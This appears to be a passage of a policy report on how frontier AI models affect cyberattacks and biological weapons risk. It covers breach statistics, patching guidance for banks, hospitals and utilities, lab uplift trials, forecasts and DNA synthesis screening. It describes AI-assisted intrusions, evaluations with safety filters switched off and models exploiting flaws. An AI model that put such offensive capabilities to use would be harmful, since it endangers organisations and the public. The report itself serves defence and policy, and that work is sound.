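The break-in is weaker evidence about what a member of the public could do. OpenAI had turned off the filters that protect its public models and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. It never meant to release the prototype, and it attributes the break-in to both models together, so the incident doesn't show that Sol could have done it alone. An ordinary user of Sol would have faced the full safeguards, and OpenAI reports that Astra's are significantly harder to get past than Sol's. Open-weight models lack these protections.

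### Is the danger exaggerated?

Sceptics argue that most attackers don't need advanced AI, because so many organisations have old, unpatched flaws and easily stolen passwords. They add that AI developers benefit from alarm, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it seem impressive. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity move.

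Outside tests don't support the idea that Anthropic made up Mythos Preview's capability. The security company XBOW tested the model with a team of ten experts, found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and called it "a major advance". According to Epoch AI, some sceptics had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the later one was clearly a big improvement in exploiting flaws. The sceptics have a stronger case when they question how special the model was, because XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

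The sceptics' claim about passwords has become weaker. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, the share for software flaws was 20% a year earlier, and the share for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. These figures count only the first step of each breach. Passwork, which sells password software, reports that in the same study attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

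Verizon's researchers mainly blame slow patching for the change, and their figures don't show that AI caused it. The figures cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the strongest models existed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that the researchers expect new AI models to make the problem worse.

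The sceptics therefore seem largely right about the breaches of 2025. But AI help is best documented for attacks on known flaws, because ExploitGym tests whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Verizon warns that attackers using AI have cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch could then be open to attack for nearly all of that time.

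## What should companies do to protect their computer systems?

Companies should mostly do what security specialists already recommended before 2026, but in hours or days rather than weeks, and prepare for some attacks to succeed anyway. Governments and industry bodies have broadly agreed on this since April. The advice may not be enough, because many firms can't work that fast and some old systems no longer get patches.

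Banks have the most developed guidance. In Britain, much of it comes from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial authorities, firms and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Operational resilience is an organisation's ability to keep essential services running through an attack or failure and recover quickly. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports the group's view that firms may have to fix flaws in days, and sometimes hours, instead of weeks. In Australia, the two financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations and then published a checklist for boards.

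### What a bank should change

Protecting a bank's systems starts with a list of what it runs, because nobody can patch a program they have forgotten about. Banks have traditionally relied on periodic checks and scheduled patching, according to *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026). CMORG, an operational resilience group, now wants firms to have a complete picture of their internet-facing systems, user accounts, AI tools and connections to suppliers, with a named owner for each (Financial Institutions News, *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, 2026). *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, from Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, tells large organisations to identify their internet-facing services every day. If someone connects a test server to the internet on Monday, an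 automated scan could find it that evening, long before a quarterly review would.

The list also has to cover suppliers. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) suggests that boards ask which providers support their critical operations and what happens if a provider that many firms use fails. EU law already requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers. The paper also mentions open-source components, which are pieces of freely available code that programmers build into other products.

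Next, the bank should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. Companies often leave an old service running because nobody has a reason to turn it off. The Australian directorate wants them to remove every unnecessary service and replace any service whose maker no longer supplies patches. In June, the British government similarly widened its own patching rules and renamed them *Security Standard Patching and Exposure Management* (2026). Removing a service protects the bank no matter how fast attackers become, and leaves the staff with less to patch.

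The pace changes most for patching. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* lists the NCSC's 2024 targets as five days for internet-facing software and a week for operating systems and applications. Many organisations were far slower, and Verizon's median was 43 days. They often escaped harm because attackers were slow too. Researchers who found a serious flaw usually told the maker privately and allowed up to 90 days for a patch, and a specialist then needed time to build a working exploit.

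AI shortens that last delay. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flawed code. The ESRB says that current models can reportedly turn that information into a usable exploit in much less than a day. A company that waits for its monthly maintenance night is therefore still running the flawed code after the patch has shown attackers where to find it.

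The number of patches is also likely to rise. In May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have sat in old code for years. The NCSC advises dealing with internet-facing systems first and automating updates where possible, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

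If every flaw is urgent, staff need a way to decide which to fix first. In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the system faces the public internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Security Boulevard's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some vulnerabilities within 3 days* (2026) reports that agencies have 72 hours to patch a flaw that meets three of the four criteria. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to adopt the rule. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its suppliers to follow matching rules.

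The ranking makes the short deadline manageable. When CISA tried it on one large agency, only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). A CISA official told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet the longer deadline.

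Delaying fixes for minor flaws is also risky, because AI models can combine several of them into a serious attack. Firms told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that they had begun to look at whole routes through their systems as well as the severity rating of each flaw, according to the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*. The Australian directorate wants rapid fixes for flaws of all severities in internet-facing services. CISA's order is compatible with this, because it lets agencies postpone fixes only for flaws that the public can't reach. However, those flaws may still help an intruder who is already inside the network.

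A bank also has to limit what an intruder can do. In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Crisanto and colleagues cite. A bank will respond too slowly if an analyst who sees an alarm has to write a report and wait for a manager. The Australian directorate recommends dividing the network into sections, giving each internet-facing service an account with as few rights as possible, and letting software respond to some alarms automatically. It wants staff to approve those automatic responses in advance and keep them narrow and reversible, because a system that cuts off a suspected intruder can also cut off customers.

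Recovery depends on clean backups, because restoring one made after the break-in may also restore the intruder's changes. The directorate specifies recent, tested backups that an intruder can't change or delete. It also wants companies to practise blocking network traffic quickly and resetting every user's password. After the AI intrusion in July, Hugging Face closed the route the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

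Finally, companies should rehearse several firms failing at once. In the usual exercise, one bank is in trouble while its suppliers and competitors operate normally. The ESRB points out that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and banks that use the same cloud provider or software could all fail at the same time. CMORG therefore tells firms to plan for large-scale patching across connected systems. The Australian checklist covers the decisions that such an exercise should test, including who may shut a service down and what to restore first. APRA and ASIC regard it as a priority gap if a board would be debating these decisions for the first time during an attack.

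### One flaw, hour by hour

Suppose a mid-sized bank has two gateways, machines that staff and business partners use to connect from outside. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, the manufacturer releases a patch for a serious flaw in them. The times below are invented, but the attackers' 12 hours fit the ESRB's "significantly less than a day", and the old routine meets the NCSC's five-day target from 2024.

| Hours since the patch | Attackers | Bank with the old routine | Bank with the new routine |
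|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start comparing the patched and unpatched versions | A notice arrives in a shared mailbox | Software matches the notice to the bank's list and alerts the engineer on duty |
| 1 | Still working | Nobody has read the notice | The engineer blocks all connections except those from a few known addresses |
| 6 to 9 | Still working | Nobody has read the notice | After a test on a copy, staff patch one gateway and then the other, check the logs for earlier break-ins and reopen the service |
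| 12 | Have a working exploit | Exposed | Patched |
| 20 | Attack thousands of gateways automatically | An intruder gets in and reaches a second machine half an hour later | The attack fails |
| 24 | Explore the networks they have entered | An analyst reads the notice and tries to find out whether the bank has this gateway | Normal work |
| 54 | Copy data | The weekly change meeting approves the patch for the weekend | Normal work |
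| 112 | Keep their access through the second machine | Staff install the patch early on Sunday and close the case | Normal work |

The old routine leaves the bank open to attack for 100 hours after the exploit exists. Meeting CISA's 72-hour limit would still leave it open for 60. With the new routine, the bank is safe mainly because the engineer blocked most connections in the first hour. Even if the exploit had been ready by hour 3, the block would have kept out nearly all attackers until the patch was in place. The engineer could act that quickly only because the board had already decided who may interrupt a service. The block also kept some of the bank's partners from connecting for eight hours.

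Neither routine keeps out an attacker who knew about the flaw before the patch existed. The bank then depends on the checks and barriers behind the gateway. CISA's order requires agencies, in certain cases, to look for signs that someone broke in before the system was patched. A bank that does this at hour 9 may find an intruder whose account has few rights and no route to the payment system, and can rebuild the gateway from a clean copy. A bank following the old routine patches the flaw without looking for intruders, so one who is already inside can stay there.

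### Software makers, hospitals and utilities

Banks can install patches only as fast as software makers write them, and those makers have a growing backlog of flaws to fix. Crisanto and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, used Claude Mythos Preview to find about 2,000 bugs, including some 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched.

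Technology makers can reduce the number of flaws that need patching by preventing whole classes of them. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants makers to adopt memory safety, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use, and processor designs such as CHERI that enforce similar limits in hardware. These measures will do little for code already in use, but makers can search that code with AI before attackers do and release patches that customers trust enough to install immediately.

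Customers delay installing security fixes partly because the fixes often come bundled with new features, which may break something. The Australian directorate advises companies to choose suppliers that deliver the two separately. Another common reason for delay is having to restart computers. According to an NHS Digital alert to British health organisations, Microsoft began switching on "hotpatch" updates by default on eligible Windows machines in May. These updates take effect without a restart, which should help on a hospital ward where someone is always using the computer.

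Hospitals can't apply all of the banks' routine, though, because a faulty update to a radiotherapy machine could injure a patient. The NCSC's rule is to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. A hospital that uses the exception should protect the machine in other ways, by keeping it off the internet and on its own section of the network, and by limiting who can connect to it. Hospitals' rehearsals also need to cover treating patients for some days without electronic records, since a hospital can't close while engineers rebuild the servers.

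Utilities have a similar problem with the equipment that controls pumps, turbines and switches. In a joint statement in June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, singled out operational systems with long update cycles as at greater risk from slow patching. A utility can still protect old controllers that it can't patch this year by putting a strong barrier between them and its office network. In the AISI test in which Mythos Preview disrupted a simulated power plant, the model started in an ordinary office network and had to cross from there into the control system.

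### Are the basics enough?

The Five Eyes agencies say that success will come from "getting the basics right, acting quickly" and making security part of business strategy. ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) similarly argues that AI will test existing controls more often and harder, rather than create entirely new kinds of risk. The break-in at nine Mexican government agencies supports this. According to Gambit, whose account Crisanto and colleagues summarise, standard measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing the network could have dealt with many of the weaknesses that the attacker used with AI help. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) adds that most attacks don't depend on AI techniques, so a company that neglects ordinary security to prepare for AI may leave itself exposed to the more common attacks.

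The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was less confident, writing in April that the new age of AI "will require more than getting the fundamentals right". Its cyber chief signed the Five Eyes statement two months later, so the two positions must be fairly close. Both include using AI for defence, which few companies would have counted among the basics a year ago.

The ESRB is more pessimistic. It concluded in July that no fully effective mitigation framework exists and that attackers will have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, although it expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. No cyber defence was fully effective before AI either, and the ESRB acknowledges having few data on how the models perform in the real world, so its forecast is largely expert judgement. But it gives good reasons to think that speed alone won't be enough, mostly because some companies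 and systems can't speed up.

When the maker of an old program stops supporting it, companies no longer get patches to install. The Five Eyes agencies call such systems "strategic liabilities", and the NCSC warns that some old technology may no longer be viable. But replacing a bank's core accounting system can take years, and the replacement brings its own risk of failure, even without an attack. Until then, the best the bank can do is isolate the old system and monitor it closely. These basic measures reduce the danger but don't remove it.

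Small firms often lack security staff. The ESRB notes that some security costs are fixed, so a small bank pays nearly as much as a large one for certain tools and specialists. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) warned its members that many organisations still need 14 days to deal with vulnerabilities, which is now too long. Small firms have also become cheaper to attack. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview but could cost as little as $50 to $100 with a DeepSeek model. At the lower price, criminals can profit from attacking firms that used to be too small to be worth the expense.

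The most realistic option for these firms is to let someone else do the patching. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, in its edition for medium-sized businesses, recommends automatic updates for browsers and operating systems, and cloud services whose provider fixes flaws for the customer. A good provider will almost certainly patch faster than a firm with one part-time technician. But thousands of firms then depend on the same few providers, which is the kind of shared exposure that worries the ESRB. The move is still probably right for an individual small firm, but the added danger falls on the system as a whole, so regulators and the providers have to deal with it.

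Insurers could also push firms to improve their security by making fast patching or tested backups a condition of cover. There is no good public evidence yet on whether insurers have changed their requirements because of frontier AI.

A company's spending on its own security does less to fix flaws in open-source software. Volunteers maintain many of the components that banks rely on, and the ESRB says that some of this software can't be updated as fast as people now find flaws in it. An AI tool that sends an unpaid maintainer 50 reports in a week may delay the important fix, because the maintainer has to work out which reports are real. A bank can isolate an affected component or switch off the feature that uses it, but it can't patch the flaw until someone writes a fix. Companies that depend on a component would do better to pay for its upkeep or lend the maintainers an engineer, preferably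 before a crisis. CMORG recommends less than this, advising firms to track their open-source dependencies and work early with suppliers and other firms in the sector.

Hurried updates can cause the kind of outage they are meant to prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. A bank that patches more often and tests less is more likely to suffer a similar outage on a smaller scale.

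The Australian directorate openly accepts this risk and wants boards to tolerate brief interruptions to internet-facing services, including those caused by a bad patch. That is sensible for a service that the bank can restore to its previous version in minutes, but riskier for a payment system that other banks depend on. Installing the update on a few machines first, as the NCSC advised in 2024, catches many bad patches but leaves the remaining machines exposed in the meantime. A bank can reduce that exposure by restricting access while it tests, as the engineer in the example did.

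The main argument against pessimism is that AI speeds up defence too. Hugging Face used language models to sort security alerts, and says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of those signals. AI also cut the analysis of the 17,000 logged events from days to hours. The company now advises others to have a model ready on their own computers for such investigations, so they don't have to depend on an outside service or send it sensitive data.

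So far, though, AI has helped more with finding problems than with fixing them. In April, representatives of Britain's financial sector said it was prepared for Mythos and similar models, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. By September, firms were telling the FCA that they could find flaws faster than they could deal with them. Even after experts had discarded a large share of the AI's findings, the rest put heavy pressure on the people who test patches and approve changes. Participants in the Australian meetings also thought defensive AI was promising but limited, and that it couldn't replace basic security measures. A bank that can afford either an AI scanner or two more engineers to test and install patches should therefore probably hire the engineers first, unless it has no backlog of known flaws.

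## How much do current models help someone make a biological weapon?

Current models help people a great deal with biology problems that can be solved at a computer, but the evidence that they help with laboratory work is much weaker. In the one large laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and there is no comparable public trial of the stronger models now on sale.

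### Why biology differs from software

An AI model that finds a software flaw can write an exploit and run it on the same computer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that causing harm with biology takes physical work. A person has to get materials and equipment, carry out procedures by hand and wait for living things to grow. A programmer who follows bad advice often sees an error message within seconds, while someone working in a laboratory may lose a week before noticing the mistake and may not know which step went wrong.

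Some of the skill needed to make a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest misuse needs only the basic skills, so they regard inexperience as weak protection.

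### Knowledge tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. When the test came out in 2025, virologists answering questions in their own fields got 22.1% right and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. SecureBio now puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's score excludes questions it refused, so it measures the model's knowledge, not what a member of the public could get from it.

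SecureBio also combines several tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies. Scores have risen from one generation to the next, although some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions.

No single company is responsible for the rise. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a test of 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens.

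The tests are becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer provide information, but that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which they think are relevant to real risks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models have matched or beaten biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures. They do worse on tasks that need expert judgment about the best approach, according to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the models AISI had tested gave better answers than before but still struggled to complete one kind of DNA design from start to finish.

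Developers rely heavily on automatically graded questions to test for biological risk. Epoch AI reviewed the companies' system cards and found that these questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI's tests have since moved closer to real laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of experiments on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

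### Trials with and without AI

A model's high score on a test is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can get the right answers out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who could use several AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Participants worked entirely on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest of the eight sets of tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI had also completed four of the sets, and the beginners with AI scored higher than them on three.

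The study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science and programming backgrounds, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. The study randomly assigned conditions only in this second group, and all participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, even the low end of the interval is a large effect. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so people were failing to ask for good answers or failing to use them.

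Results in the laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do these tasks, and the staff who marked the results didn't know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of the two funders and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

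Four people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The partial results were better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a threefold benefit from those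 models unlikely.

### Why good scores led to so little at the bench

One reason is that beginners don't know what to ask. Experts write the questions in knowledge tests, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may leave out an important detail and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

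The models also gave a lot of wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. They found that only 29 people had tried a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had compared those 12 with the 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right materials, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and some then used them.

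About half of the people who got as far as choosing materials failed at a problem they could have solved on a computer, and better models should help most with problems of that kind. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 41% may make the bench work look easier than it was, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest.

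Trials are also slow compared with AI development. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model in each study and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the spring of 2026, and randomised trials were among the slowest. By the time a biosecurity trial that started today was published, developers would probably have replaced the models it tested.

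### The sceptics' case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on chatbots that help people find information and make plans, and on specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules. They judged much of this research speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

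Trials since then support the sceptics on one point, because models that outscored virologists in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the trials also weaken the claim that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find, since Zhang's beginners had the internet in both conditions and did far better with AI. The complaint about weak methods is also weaker now that researchers have run a randomised trial with a preregistered main measure.

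The remaining sceptical case depends mostly on hands-on skill, and the laboratory trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half the participants without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only one in fifteen of that group finished the three core tasks, even though the organisers had supplied everything they needed and simplified some of the work. Participants also did each task separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them into one project.

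### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

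The experts also thought precautions would reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. Their estimate for the same scenario fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

The institute then asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of participants who would finish the core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

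| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people forget how hard a skill was to learn. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of the AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

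These percentages are useful mainly for their direction. The first group of experts said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the best virologists on the test. AI had done so by the second survey, but the median answer was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups were different people, which may explain some of the gap, but the results still suggest that forecasters change their minds less in response to a test score than they say they would.

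GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its risk estimate on the number of people who could carry out an attack. If AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a fairly complex virus, and also helped them plan its use, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The laboratory trial found no increase in ability of that size, but its participants were beginners and the models they used are now old.

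### Agents that operate biological tools

Biologists use many specialised programs, some of them AI systems trained on biological data, to predict how a protein will behave or design a new one. Most of these programs are hard to use without training. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warned that general-purpose AI agents could operate them on a user's behalf. A beginner could then use programs that once required an expert, and an expert could combine several of them to design something more dangerous than they could before.

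So far, AI agents are better at choosing biological tools than at running them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could sometimes operate the two tools in the study, but most were inconsistent and often mishandled the data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert user may struggle to get dependable results. The leading closed models also refused many of the riskier tasks.

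Restricting access to biological AI tools may not be enough, because a capable model might rebuild one from published papers. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards reproduced published tools and in some cases exceeded the published results. There is less evidence that models can invent new threats. Two pandemic experts tried to get such ideas from the same model and told OpenAI that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways, according to a passage Turner quotes.

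### What a biosecurity officer can conclude

A biosecurity officer at a university or health ministry should assume that many more people can now do the computer-based parts of the work, such as choosing a method, interpreting data or working out why an experiment failed, though nobody has a reliable count. For bench work, the best estimate is that mid-2025 models made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single task but did not visibly improve their chance of finishing the whole sequence. Current models probably help more, since they make fewer of the errors that held those beginners back.

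The number of capable people that a multiplier like 1.4 adds depends on how many there already were. It adds eight if 20 people in a region could already do a task, and 2,000 if 5,000 could. Most places have far more people with some biological training than people who could make a virus unaided, so a small improvement in the trained group could matter more than a large one among complete beginners.

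That group may also get more out of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Many of them already have the manual skills that the trial's beginners lacked, but no one has tested them in a laboratory trial of similar size. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying uses of Claude for biological research, all by scientists, that Anthropic disclosed in September. These cases are not a representative sample, because the company chose to publish them, but they give the officer reason to pay at least as much attention to trained people with laboratory access as to outsiders.

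The trial can't show whether AI makes it easier to get materials or set up a laboratory, because the organisers provided both. An attacker would have to obtain them, so controls on ordering materials and using equipment still work against people who no longer need expert advice.

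## What should DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services do?

DNA suppliers should check the order and the customer before shipping. Laboratories should know who their clients are and where their DNA comes from, and health services should prepare to catch and contain an outbreak from any source. These precautions work whichever AI model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none. Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. A US policy of 5 November 2026 makes screening a condition of federal research money, but private buyers in the US can still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

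### How a supplier handles an order

Scientists who need a piece of DNA often buy it online. They send a supplier the sequence, which is the order of the chemical units (nucleotides, or bases) along the strand, and the supplier sends back the molecule by post. This step turns a design on a computer into physical genetic material, so Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, treat it as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse.

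Suppose a university team that works on vaccines orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the sequence with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and finds a match. Staff check that the customer exists, works at the university and has a good reason to want the gene. A trained reviewer also examines the match, which may be a false alarm because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous relatives. If the supplier is satisfied, it ships the gene. Otherwise it refuses the order and may report it to the authorities. In both cases it keeps a record so that investigators can later trace the DNA to its buyer.

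No good public figure exists for how much screening adds to the price of an order. Most of the cost is probably staff time, which depends on how often the software raises an alarm. A hypothetical supplier might receive 20,000 orders a month and spend half an hour reviewing each alarm. If the software flags 1% of orders, review takes 100 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. At 5%, it takes 500 hours, or about three jobs. Small suppliers can buy screening from specialist companies, nearly all of them American, instead of building their own system.

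DNA suppliers began screening orders long before chatbots existed. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private organisations developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, a company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the purchase. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. Its members now include BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two large Chinese companies, although China has no national guidance on screening.

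Screening outside that group is patchy. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones were inconsistent. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. A company that doesn't screen avoids the expense and can charge less, so voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage.

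### The US policy of November 2026

Under the new US policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers on an approved list. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, says the government will phase in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027.

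CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards and tests the screening systems. To get on the list, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

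The main change from the 2024 rules, which largely let suppliers vouch for themselves, is verification. Those rules initially covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides and would have lowered the minimum to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy therefore reaches the 50-nucleotide minimum about a year later than the government had planned, but with better evidence that suppliers do the checks. A shorter minimum means that more orders are screened. It also tends to produce more false alarms, because a short stretch of DNA is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance.

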